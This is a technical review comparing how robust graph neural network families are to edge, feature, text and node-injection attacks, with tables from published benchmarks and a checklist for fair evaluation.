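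Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite. Among the models from the eight, their APPNP with $\alpha=0.9$ was the most robust under Nettack. Only about 1% of its output comes from paths of two or more steps, compared with 56% for two rounds of plain averaging on a graph where every node has three neighbours, so it is far more local. An MLP is more local still because it uses no edges, so false edges can't affect it.

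Wu and colleagues also compared the hidden vectors of 25 attacked nodes and found smoother patterns in APPNP and AirGNN than in GraphSAGE and GIN. But repeated averaging smooths vectors with or without an attack, and GIN's sums naturally vary more because nodes differ in degree.

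## When the attacker changes features or adds nodes

The families that do best against false edges can do worst when the attacker changes features instead. APPNP is the clearest example. In tests on graphs with real text, it usually did better than GCN and GAT when the attacker changed edges, but it did worse than both on every graph when the attacker rewrote the text of the nodes to be classified. When the attacker adds nodes, the results depend more on how each model was trained and set up than on its family.

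### Three places for a false value

In the small example, a target and its three neighbours all have the value 1. An attacker can give one node the value $-1$. That node can be the target (attack B), one of its neighbours, or a new node linked to the target (attack A, carried out as an injection). The table shows each model's result after one step. The clean result is 4 for GIN and 1 for the others.

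| Model | Target's own value | A neighbour's value | A new neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| APPNP, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GraphSAGE, equal weights | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| APPNP, $\alpha=0.9$ | $-0.85$ | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GIN | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Except for GIN, whose scale is different, the models rank in the reverse order in the first column compared with the other two. A model that puts more weight on a node's own features is more robust to false neighbours but less robust to a false value in the node itself. Changing an existing neighbour does more damage than adding a new one, because it also removes a true value.

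Attackers who change features or add nodes can also choose the false value, unlike those who only change edges. To bring the result to zero through one existing neighbour, they need a value of $-3$ against the plain average, $-5$ against GraphSAGE and $-39$ against APPNP with $\alpha=0.9$. Features that record whether a word occurs don't allow such values, but other features may. Against GAT, attackers can also look for features that give the false neighbour a high attention score.

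Attacks through a single neighbour can also work in practice. *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein et al., 2020) changed the features of one node to make the model misclassify another. The attack worked on GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, even when the attacker could not choose which node to change.

### Rewritten text reverses the order of APPNP and GCN

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares edge attacks with text attacks on the same models. Its ten graphs contain papers, Wikipedia articles, social media users and products, each with its own text. An encoder, which was the language model RoBERTa in the main experiments, turns the text into features. Of the eight models in this report, the study includes GCN, GAT and APPNP.

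The edge attack changed 20% of the edges, using a GCN as the surrogate. In the text attack, the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes. It was told to avoid the node's true class and, where possible, the classes of its neighbours. Both attacks took place after training, and the test nodes were not in the training graph. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of the graphs. History is a graph of history books.

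| Graph | GCN, edges | GAT, edges | APPNP, edges | GCN, text | GAT, text | APPNP, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 59.3 |
| Citeseer | 62.7 | 63.6 | 70.4 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| PubMed | 82.9 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 67.6 |
| WikiCS | 31.5 | 49.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 |
| History | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

Without an attack, the three models scored within about three points of one another on each of these graphs. APPNP came first on nine of the ten graphs under the edge attack, but last on all eight graphs tested under the text attack.

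APPNP seems to have classified very few of the rewritten nodes correctly on some graphs. On Citeseer it scored 42.6%, below the 45.5% it would have scored if it had misclassified every rewritten node and kept its clean accuracy of 75.8% on the rest. The comparison is rough because the attack favoured nodes with few neighbours, so the rest were not a random sample. GCN scored 59.1% on the same graph, so it must have classified many of the rewritten nodes correctly with the help of their neighbours.

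The likely cause is $\alpha$, the share of its initial prediction that each node keeps. Lei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 by accuracy on clean validation data. A good text encoder makes a node's own text more informative, which can favour a large $\alpha$, and this selection doesn't account for text that an attacker might later falsify. On Cora, APPNP lost 6 points to the text attack with simple word counts as features, but 25 with RoBERTa. On Citeseer it lost about 33 points with either type of feature, so a better encoder doesn't always make the problem worse.

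The ranking changed again when the attack came before training. When the attacker replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes, APPNP was more accurate than both GCN and GAT on five of seven graphs, and on Cora it lost no accuracy. The nodes it had to classify still had their true texts, so its large weight on a node's own features did no harm. APPNP also ranked first on six of the seven graphs when the attacker poisoned the edges. Its weakness is therefore limited to cases where the node being classified has false features.

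### Small edits transfer badly between encoders

GPT-4o-mini replaced whole texts, which a reader might notice. Lei and colleagues also tried TextFooler, an attack that swaps individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. They chose the swaps to fool a GCN that used MiniLM, a small language model, as its encoder. The table shows accuracy on Cora before and after the attack.

| Model | MiniLM features | RoBERTa features |
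|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 → 57.3 | 87.8 → 87.4 |
| GAT | 87.3 → 64.9 | 87.7 → 86.8 |
| APPNP | 84.9 → 53.8 | 84.8 → 79.4 |

GCN lost 29 points when it used the encoder the attacker had assumed, but almost nothing when it used a different one. The surrogate in a text attack therefore includes the encoder as well as the GNN. Every family can look robust in a test where the target model's encoder differs from the one the attacker assumed. APPNP was the least accurate of the three in both columns, as it was when the attacker replaced whole texts.

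### Is robustness to edges bought with robustness to text?

Lei and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between resisting edge attacks and resisting text attacks. GNNGuard, the defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes, is one example. With RoBERTa features, it scored 83.6% on Cora under the edge attack but only 51.9% under the text attack. If a target's text is false, its true neighbours look dissimilar, so GNNGuard removes the edges that could have corrected the prediction.

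But the trade-off isn't strict. GAT beat GCN on eight of ten graphs under the edge attack and on five of eight under the text attack. APPNP's results under poisoning don't show a trade-off either.

A model might also avoid the trade-off by detecting which of its inputs is false. SFT-auto, the team's own model, is a language model trained to recognise nodes whose text doesn't fit. It classifies those nodes from their neighbours alone. When the edges look suspicious instead, it keeps the node's text and drops dissimilar neighbours. On Cora it scored 82.6% under the edge attack and 76.8% under the text attack, a much smaller gap than APPNP's.

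SFT-auto had an advantage in this test, though, because its training included nodes whose text had been swapped for text from another class, which closely resembles the attack. Even so, plain GCN and GAT outperformed it by more than four points on Cora's rewritten texts. When the researchers replaced the language model with a GCN, the GCN was much worse at detecting false text.

### How weight matrices amplify a false feature

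A different approach is to limit how far any change in the features can move the output. In a GCN layer, multiplying by $\hat{A}$ never lengthens a vector, and ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Only the weight matrix $W$ can make a false feature count for more. If $X'$ holds the features after the attack, and $Z$ and $Z'$ the class scores before and after it, then for $L$ layers

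$$\|Z-Z'\| \le \|W_1\|\cdots\|W_L\|\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector.

The bound for GIN has an additional factor for each layer, because GIN's sum can also lengthen vectors. As with edge changes, the bound is larger partly just because GIN's scores are larger.

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (Abbahaddou et al., 2024) derives bounds for GCN and GIN that also depend on the weight matrices. It uses these bounds to develop GCORN, a version of GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix doesn't change the length of vectors, so its norm is 1.

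Making all the weights smaller would also reduce the bound, but it would shrink the margins in the same proportion, so an attack would flip just as many predictions. Near-orthonormal weights help because they scale all directions almost equally, which leaves an attacker no especially sensitive direction to exploit. If a matrix instead stretched vectors tenfold in one direction and left the others unchanged, an attacker could put the whole budget into that direction and turn a change of length 0.1 into one of length 1.

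Lei and colleagues found that, with RoBERTa features, GCORN was less accurate than plain GCN on all eight graphs when the attacker rewrote the text. On PubMed, GCORN was one point more accurate than GCN without an attack (89.8% versus 88.8%) but almost six points less accurate under the text attack (74.5% versus 80.1%).

This is consistent with the bound, which is informative only when the features change a little. Replacing a paper's text with text from another class changes the features about as much as the two classes differ, and a model that can tell the classes apart by their text has to respond to a change that large. GCORN's design suits small edits better than wholesale replacement.

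### Nodes added after training

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) ranked models mainly by how well they withstand injection attacks. They tested six of the eight models, leaving out ChebNet and AirGNN, on five graphs with 2,680 to 659,574 nodes. Each attack took place after training and used a GCN as the surrogate. They kept the test nodes out of the training graph because a defender who had seen them could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the added ones.

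On Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each to attack 804 test nodes. On Aminer, the largest graph, whose nodes are also papers, the limit was 1,500 nodes with up to 100 edges each. The added nodes' features had to stay within the range of the real nodes' features.

Zheng and colleagues also grouped the benchmark's test nodes by degree, or number of links. They excluded the 5% of nodes with the lowest degree and the 5% with the highest, divided the rest into three equal groups by degree and drew test nodes from each. TDGIA, an attack that adds nodes where the graph's structure looks most vulnerable, lowered GAT's accuracy on Aminer by 17.5 points in the low-degree group, 5.9 in the middle group and 0.7 in the high-degree group.

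Among the undefended models, GAT and GIN generally did well on several graphs, while APPNP and SGC were more sensitive to attack. The order varied from graph to graph. Two general defences often changed a model's position more than its family did:

- Layer normalisation rescales each node's vector by that vector's own mean and standard deviation, both at the input and between layers. Unlike batch normalisation, it brings the oversized vector of a GIN hub back to an ordinary length.
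- Adversarial training, in this version, adds malicious nodes to the training graph at every step and trains the model to classify the genuine nodes correctly anyway.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on Aminer's low-degree group.

| Model | No attack | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 60.8 | 43.9 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| GCN, layer normalisation | 58.1 | 53.5 |
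| GIN, layer normalisation | 56.8 | 51.1 |
| SGC, layer normalisation | 60.2 | 56.7 |

Adversarial training raised GAT's accuracy under attack by 17 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. That gain is larger than the 13-point gap between the best and worst of the four models with layer normalisation. But adversarial training doesn't help every model this much. On Cora, GIN ranked lower with it than with layer normalisation. The defender also trained against the same kind of attack it later faced, added nodes, so these gains might not carry over to false edges or rewritten text.

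Layer normalisation did little for GAT here, but SGC with layer normalisation came third among all the defended and undefended models on both Cora and Aminer. On Cora it scored 76.9%, compared with 64.8% for GCN with the same defence. These scores are averages over the attacks, with about two thirds of the weight on the most damaging one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that APPNP and SGC are sensitive because they spread information over many hops, but SGC's results with layer normalisation show that a model can do this without being fragile.

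APPNP's poor result may have a more specific cause. The benchmark ran it with $\alpha=0.01$ and ten steps, so $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of the weight in its output goes to the predictions after ten rounds of averaging. The residual connection that protects APPNP against false neighbours therefore had very little weight. This makes the result weak evidence about APPNP at its usual setting of $\alpha=0.1$, and even weaker evidence about the 0.9 that Zhu and colleagues used.

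Lei and colleagues got the opposite result for APPNP in an injection test with a similar budget. They added 60 nodes with about 17 edges each to Cora and used a language model to write the new nodes' texts. They also ran the test on Citeseer and PubMed, using three encoders and two budgets on each dataset. APPNP beat GCN, and GCN beat GAT, in all 18 combinations. The gap was widest on Citeseer with word-count features and twice the budget, where APPNP scored 60.3%, GCN 33.3% and GAT 27.9%.

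These tests also contradict the benchmark's good result for GAT, though perhaps less than they seem to. Undefended GAT reached the benchmark's top ten on Aminer and on Flickr, a graph of images, but not on Cora or Citeseer, the two citation graphs that both studies used. Neither study computed its attacks on GAT itself. Ngo and colleagues also point out that the benchmark covers no targeted attacks, no poisoning and no comparison between homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

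On Cora, the encoder mattered far more than the GNN family. At the larger attack budget, GCN, GAT and APPNP scored between 47% and 51% with word-count features, and between 80% and 86% with RoBERTa. The attacker designed the new nodes for word-count features, so an attacker who designed them for RoBERTa could probably lower the RoBERTa scores much further.

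## Choosing the graphs, the target nodes and the training procedure

Anyone comparing GNN families must first choose the graphs, the target nodes and a training procedure. These choices can matter more than the differences between models. When Ngo and colleagues repeated their attacks on untuned models, the misclassification rate changed by 5.2 points on average. In their Nettack evasion test, GraphSAGE beat the runner-up, GIN, by only 3.7 points.

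### Which false edges do damage

Zhu and colleagues proved two theorems about which edges an attacker should change, in the same simplified two-layer linear setting as their Theorem 3. In this setting, a share $h$ of each node's neighbours belong to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The attacker makes one change, involving the target and a second node, called the gambit, which the model classifies correctly.

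Theorem 1 covers graphs where edges join nodes of the same class at least as often as chance would. On these graphs, a change helps the attacker only if it lowers homophily, either by linking the target to a node of another class or by removing a link to a node of its own class. Some changes that lower homophily do no harm. Changing the target's own edges does more damage than changing edges further away.

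On heterophilous graphs, Theorem 2 makes the answer depend on degree. With $C$ classes, a target with at most $C-2$ neighbours is still vulnerable only to changes that lower homophily. For a target with a higher degree $d$, the same is true as long as the gambit has fewer links than

$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}.$$

If the gambit has at least that many links and $h$ is low enough, the rule reverses, and the attacker gains only by linking the target to a node of its own class or cutting its link to a node of another class. With five classes and a target of degree 10, the threshold is about 6.9, so the gambit must have at least seven links. For a gambit with 20 links, the reversal requires $h$ below about 0.08.

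A link to a node of the target's own class can do harm because that node passes on an average over itself and its neighbours. Suppose none of its neighbours share its class. With two neighbours, its own class makes up a third of the average. With 20 neighbours spread evenly over four other classes, its own class makes up 5% and each of the others 24%. In such a graph, the average from a well-connected node therefore resembles the other classes more than the node's own.

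Zhu and colleagues tested the theorems on five real graphs by letting Nettack make one change per target. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, every effective change lowered homophily, as Theorem 1 predicts. On the Facebook and patent graphs, only 50% and 65% of the effective changes, respectively, lowered homophily as measured by the nodes' true classes. But every effective change on these two graphs joined nodes that GCN had assigned to different classes, so the effect depended on how the model classified the gambit node.

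This check does not test the most surprising part of Theorem 2. Nettack never used a gambit with more than five links on the Facebook and patent graphs, so the reversal had little chance to appear. Some agreement was also to be expected, because Nettack picks its edges with a linear two-layer surrogate much like the model in the theorems.

### How the order of models changes on Chameleon and Squirrel

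Chameleon and Squirrel, the two heterophilous graphs in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, consist of Wikipedia pages joined by mutual links. They are much denser than the citation graphs, with about 16 and 42 edges per node, compared with fewer than two in Cora. A difference in results between these graphs and Cora could therefore come from density as well as heterophily.

The table shows the percentage of targets each model misclassified after a single post-training change to the graph. The fast gradient attack (FGA) changes the edges to which a GCN's loss is most sensitive. Nettack and PR-BCD also used a GCN as the surrogate here.

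| Graph and model | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 29.6 | 27.9 | 32.1 |
| Cora, GIN | 26.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.1 |
| Chameleon, GCN | 3.1 | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| Chameleon, GIN | 4.0 | 40.9 | 27.7 |
| Chameleon, GraphSAGE | 8.8 | 28.9 | 20.4 |
| Squirrel, GCN | 1.9 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Squirrel, GraphSAGE | 19.1 | 30.8 | 36.3 |

On Cora, the three attacks do similar damage and rank the models in the same order. On Chameleon and Squirrel, Nettack barely affects GCN, while FGA and PR-BCD flip most of its predictions with one edge. Under FGA and PR-BCD, GraphSAGE is more robust than GCN on these two graphs by more than 30 points, but testing only with Nettack would suggest the opposite. These gaps are larger than the standard deviations between runs, which reach 19 points in the table.

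Ngo and colleagues also averaged the results for each kind of graph over all attacks and undefended models. One change caused 34.0% of targets to be misclassified on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the citation graphs. With five changes, the rate was higher on the citation graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs. These averages don't cover the same models, though, because Ngo and colleagues stopped any job that ran longer than 120 hours, which excluded GIN and PNA on Squirrel and PNA on Chameleon.

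On Chameleon, GNNGuard misclassified 0.00% of the targets under every attack and budget because it had removed every edge in the graph, where linked pages have dissimilar features. Without edges, it classifies each page from that page's features alone, so false edges can't affect it, but it also can't use the information in the real ones.

The same defence failed on the Facebook graph that Zhu and colleagues used, where only 0.6% of its predictions on the targets were correct after Nettack. So how a defence performs on one heterophilous graph doesn't predict how it performs on another. A count of flipped predictions should also be reported with the model's clean accuracy, because a model that ignores its input will have no flipped predictions, however inaccurate it is.

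### Graphs whose edges are worth using

A test of structural attacks is most informative on a graph whose edges improve predictions, because otherwise a defender could use an MLP, which ignores the edges. The clean accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for the whole test set show that how much the edges help varies between graphs.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Facebook | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
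| GCN | 83.1 | 75.3 | 54.2 | 26.7 |
| GAT | 83.7 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 27.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 74.6 | 56.6 | 27.2 |
| APPNP, $\alpha=0.9$ | 72.9 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 27.4 |
| MLP (no edges) | 64.6 | 67.7 | 56.6 | 26.3 |

On Cora, the best GNN beats the MLP by 19 points. On the patent graph, the lead is about one point, and all five models do only slightly better than random guessing among five classes. The damage Nettack does there shows how badly false edges can mislead a GNN, but it gives little reason to choose one GNN over another, since none of them was worth using instead of the MLP.

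The Facebook graph has two classes, and GCN does worse on it than the MLP even without an attack. But GAT does five points better than the MLP, so the edges carry some information. A low homophily value is therefore not enough to decide whether a graph is suitable. Comparing the GNNs with an MLP on the clean graph is a more direct check.

### An artificial test of community structure

Real graphs differ in many ways at once, so Wu and colleagues also generated artificial graphs in which they could vary a single property. They used the LFR generator, named after its three inventors, which produces graphs made up of communities. A parameter $\mu$ sets the share of each node's links that lead outside its community, so at $\mu=0$ no links connect different communities. The table shows GCN's accuracy in percent.

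| Attack | $\mu=0$ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole graph) | 71.9 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Metattack, 10% | 70.5 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| None (Nettack targets) | 71.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nettack, 2 changes | 50.1 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Nettack, 4 changes | 14.7 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 93.2 | 79.8 | 71.1 |

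Wu and colleagues conclude that training on very regular graphs makes a GNN vulnerable and that moderate irregularity helps, with the best results at $\mu=0.06$, but the numbers are too erratic to support this. The idea is still plausible, because a model that has seen some links between communities might learn to rely less on any one of them.

At $\mu=0.06$, GCN classified 61.2% of the targets correctly after two changes and 93.2% after four. The larger budget also did less damage at 0.08 and 0.10. An attacker with four changes can always do at least as well as one with two, so the two rows probably come from different targets or different graphs. Metattack lowered GCN's accuracy by only 1.4 points at $\mu=0$, where the graph was supposed to be most vulnerable, and by 12.8 points at 0.04.

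The experiment used only GCN, so even if the numbers were consistent, they wouldn't show whether community structure changes how the families rank in robustness. The range of $\mu$ is also narrow. If the communities match the classes, which Wu and colleagues don't state, all six graphs have a homophily of at least 0.90, well above Cora's 0.80. Testing several families with $\mu$ up to about 0.8 would be much more informative.

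### Which nodes to attack

In most studies of targeted attacks, researchers choose targets as in the original Nettack experiments. They take the ten nodes that the model classifies correctly with the largest margins, the ten it classifies correctly with the smallest, and 20 more at random. This gives 40 targets, some easy to flip and some hard. This method works well for comparing two attacks on one model but causes problems when comparing models.

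Choosing only target nodes that one model classifies correctly biases the comparison between models. Suppose GCN and GraphSAGE each classify 80 of 100 nodes correctly, and 70 of those are the same nodes. If the targets are the 80 nodes that GCN classified correctly, GCN starts at 100% accuracy and GraphSAGE at 87.5%, before any attack. Zhu and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing targets at random. They warn that it is worst on heterophilous graphs, where GCN can be much less accurate than GraphSAGE.

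Random targets have a drawback too. They include nodes that a model misclassifies without any attack, so accuracy after the attack mixes ordinary errors with the attacker's successes. Reporting each model's clean accuracy on the same targets, as Zhu and colleagues did, separates the two.

Ngo and colleagues started every model at 100% accuracy, but only by giving each model its own targets, chosen from the nodes it already classified correctly. On a graph where most predictions are wrong, these nodes are also unusual. GCN reached only 27.2% accuracy on the clean Squirrel graph in the oversmoothing experiments by Shirzadi and colleagues, so choosing targets this way for a similar model would exclude nearly three quarters of the graph.

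The other problem is that studies target few high-degree (well-connected) nodes unless they deliberately include them, and these nodes are much harder to attack. In the poisoning tests by Ngo and colleagues, undefended models misclassified high-degree targets only 5% to 28% of the time. The next table shows misclassification by degree in the evasion tests, averaged over four undefended models and three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD).

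| Degree of the target | Cora, % misclassified | Citeseer, % misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 2 | 84 | 83 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline is steep overall, though not perfectly smooth. At degree 12 on Cora, the standard deviation is 41 points, probably because few targets have exactly that degree. Because the decline is so steep, any average depends on the degrees of the targets included. Including targets chosen by degree lowered the misclassification rate by about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD against GCN on PubMed, the difference reached 26 points at three changes.

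Part of this resistance comes from the budget, which allowed at most five changes whatever the target's degree. In the small example, four false neighbours bring a plain average to zero when the target has three true ones. When the target has 14 true neighbours, it takes 15 false ones to do this, and five only lower the average from 1 to 0.5. Well-connected nodes lose much of this advantage if the budget grows with the degree, as it did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

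A fixed budget is still realistic when each false edge takes the attacker the same effort. Then a defender whose important nodes are well connected should expect far fewer successful attacks than most published averages suggest. The figures by degree are averages over four models, so they don't show whether the gap between families grows or shrinks with degree. Researchers comparing families could find out with almost no extra work by reporting each model's results separately for low-degree and high-degree targets.

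### What tuning changes

Of the three teams behind the main comparisons, only Ngo and colleagues searched for the best settings for every model on every split. They used clean validation data and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, stopping early after 50 epochs without improvement. To measure the effect of this search, they ran the attacks again on models with fixed settings. Individual misclassification rates differed by up to 16 points in one direction and 19 in the other. The effect was clearest for GIN under poisoning with SGA, the attack designed for large graphs, where tuning changed the rate by 15.3 points on average over the five budgets.

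On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable than the untuned ones, but on PubMed some were more robust, especially GraphSAGE. A likely reason is that the search selects only for clean accuracy. On Cora, a model gains accuracy by relying on a node's neighbours, and a structural attacker exploits that reliance. On PubMed, a node's own features are nearly enough to classify it, so a well-tuned model with separate weights for those features gains less from relying on the edges.

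This doesn't make untuned models a better choice for a fair test. Someone who deploys a GNN will tune it for accuracy, so attackers will face the tuned version. An untuned model may also resist attacks only because it has learned little from the edges, in which case it lacks the accuracy that was the reason for using a GNN.

In their search, Ngo and colleagues tried three values for each of seven settings, which gives the 2,187 combinations per model. One setting was whether a layer combines neighbours by sum, average or maximum, and the search covered all three options for GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE. This matters for comparing families because a tuned "GIN" could average its neighbours and a tuned "GraphSAGE" could add them up.

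The benchmark's ranking of GraphSAGE above GIN is therefore weaker evidence about averaging versus summing than the models' names suggest. The ranking compares two layer implementations, each in the form that gave the best validation accuracy. The models could also differ in depth, because the search allowed three to five layers for GIN and two to four for the other two models.

Different choices on different splits might also explain why GIN's results vary so much. When Nettack made one change per target on PubMed after training, GIN misclassified 33.6% of the targets with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, while GCN misclassified 33.7% with a standard deviation of 3.4. A difference of a few points between GIN and another model on PubMed could therefore be due to chance, even after 15 runs.

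The effect of depth also depends on the number of labels. In another test, Wu and colleagues attacked GCNs of two, three and four layers. With 10% of Cora's nodes labelled, accuracy under Metattack first rose and then fell as they added layers. When they increased the number of labels along with the depth, accuracy kept rising. They conclude that larger models are more robust if they have enough data, but the extra labels alone may have caused the improvement.

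### How to recognise a badly trained model

Clean accuracy is the easiest check on training. The next table compares Wu and colleagues' clean accuracies with Zhu and colleagues'. Both teams used the largest connected component of each graph. Zhu and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes, and Wu and colleagues mention the same share in their test of depth.

| Model | Cora, Wu | Cora, Zhu | Citeseer, Wu | Citeseer, Zhu |
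|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5 | 83.1 | 67.1 | 75.3 |
| GAT | 75.5 | 83.7 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| GIN | 70.2 | not tested | 63.7 | not tested |
| ChebNet | 59.3 | not tested | 53.0 | not tested |
| MLP (no edges) | not tested | 64.6 | not tested | 67.7 |

On Cora, GraphSAGE scores 16 points lower in Wu and colleagues' study than in the other study, GCN 10 points lower and GAT 8. Wu and colleagues' training therefore hurt GraphSAGE most. Because the shortfalls are unequal, they can change the order of the models as well as lower their scores.

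The other study has no ChebNet score for comparison, but 59.3% is suspiciously low. A ChebNet that used only its weights for a node's own features would be an MLP, so a well-trained ChebNet should do at least about as well as the MLP, which scores 64.6%. On Citeseer, ChebNet scores almost 15 points below the MLP. Its extra weights may have led it to overfit the few labels under settings that suited smaller models.

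A poorly trained model can also look robust, because it has learned too little for an attack to do much damage. On Amazon Photo, GIN scored only 29.6% on the clean graph and lost two points to Metattack, while GCN lost 26. Ranking the models by accuracy lost would put GIN first.

The very low Nettack scores of GCN, GIN and AirGNN on PubMed need a different explanation, because these models had trained normally. The table shows the Nettack scores alongside accuracy on the clean graph and after random changes to 5% of the edges, all from the same study.

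| Model | PubMed, clean | PubMed, random changes | PubMed, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.2 | 77.6 | 28.3 |
| GIN | 77.3 | 76.7 | 28.7 |
| AirGNN | 79.6 | 79.0 | 30.0 |
| ChebNet | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| SGC | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| GAT | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| APPNP | 79.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.9 |

For the last five models, the scores under Nettack are within about one point of those after random changes. SGC's drop to 74.5% is almost identical in both cases. This would make sense if the five scores were accuracies over the whole test set, where a few dozen attacked nodes make hardly any difference, while the three low scores covered only the targets. Wu and colleagues don't say which nodes they scored, so this is a guess. If it is right, GAT's first place on PubMed and GraphSAGE's lead of almost 50 points over GCN result from the scoring rather than from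 differences in the models' robustness.

### Starting weights

Training begins from random weights, and the method used to draw them can also make a noticeable difference to robustness. Ngo and colleagues cite *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, a 2024 paper by Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, for this finding. They didn't tune the method themselves because that would have required more than 446,000 additional experiments.

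Instead, they kept the usual initialisation for each model, which was Glorot for GCN and Kaiming for GIN and GraphSAGE. Both draw random weights around zero, but Kaiming's standard formula gives them twice the variance in a layer with as many inputs as outputs. Larger weights can amplify a change in the input, although training may shrink them.

GCN and GraphSAGE therefore differed in their starting weights as well as their design, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects. To find out whether this matters, it would be enough to train each model with both methods and check whether their ranking under attack stays the same, without running a full search.

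### A checklist before the attack

- Include an MLP, and base the ranking on graphs where at least one GNN clearly beats it without an attack.
- Test on graphs with both high and low homophily. For each graph, state the homophily, the number of classes, the average degree and whether the graph is the full version or the largest connected component.
- Draw one random set of targets and use it for every model. Report each model's clean accuracy on those targets, and score all models on the same nodes after the attack.
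- Separate the results for low-degree and high-degree targets, and say whether the budget grows with degree.
- Tune every model on clean validation data with a similar number of trials. Fix the settings that define a family, such as the sum in GIN and the average in GraphSAGE.
- Compare clean accuracies with those in other studies that used the same graph and share of labels. Retrain a model that falls far short, or leave it out of the ranking.
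- Repeat the experiment with several choices of labelled nodes and several random starts, and report the spread. Miller and colleagues' results show that the choice of labelled nodes alone can multiply the number of changes an attacker needs.
- Run a control with random edge changes. If a model gains several points from them, or if a larger budget does less damage than a smaller one, look for an error before interpreting the results.

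## Choosing the structural attack

Most tests of structural robustness choose false edges by attacking a GCN or a closely related model, then use the same edges against every model. This measures how well each model withstands an attack designed for GCN, so models that work differently can look more robust than they are. The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GraphSAGE is more robust than GCN on the large graph ogbn-arxiv under one attack and less robust under another.

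### How a GCN surrogate flatters other models

Suppose GCN and GAT both classify a target correctly with a margin of 0.6, and an attacker can link the target to either node a or node b.

| Edge added | GCN's margin | GAT's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| To node a | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| To node b | 0.1 | −0.1 |

An attacker who uses GCN as the surrogate chooses node a. This flips GCN's prediction but not GAT's, so GAT looks more robust. With GAT as the surrogate, the attacker would choose node b, which would flip GAT's prediction but not GCN's, and GCN would look more robust. A single edge is enough to flip either model's prediction.

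More generally, let $s(e)$ be the damage that a change $e$ does to the surrogate and $t(e)$ the damage it does to the model under test. Then

$$t\big(\arg\max_e s(e)\big) \le \max_e t(e).$$

A transferred attack measures the left side, while the right side is the worst case. The two are equal if the surrogate is the model under test. Otherwise the test can overstate robustness, and tends to do so more for models that react to different edges than the surrogate does.

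Six of the seven attacks in Ngo and colleagues' main comparison need a surrogate model. SGA used an SGC and the other five used a GCN, so none of the six used a surrogate resembling GraphSAGE or GIN.

### The reversal on ogbn-arxiv

The seventh attack, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that uses no model. Whether it adds or removes an edge is random. To add one, it links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified on ogbn-arxiv with five changes per target.

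| Attack | Surrogate | GCN, evasion | GraphSAGE, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GraphSAGE, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | none | 36.7 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | GCN | 39.3 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 26.0 |
| SGA | SGC | 58.7 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 74.7 |

At every budget from one to five changes, which model is more robust depends on whether the attack is PR-BCD or SGA, both before and after training. Each figure covers only 150 attacks on a single split of the data, but the gaps at five changes are too large to come from noise between runs alone.

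The reversal more likely comes from how the attacks search for edges than from their surrogates, because SGC and GCN are so alike. In Li and colleagues' design, SGA adds edges only to nodes in the class that the surrogate ranks second most likely for the target. Neighbours from the most plausible wrong class could well mislead many kinds of model.

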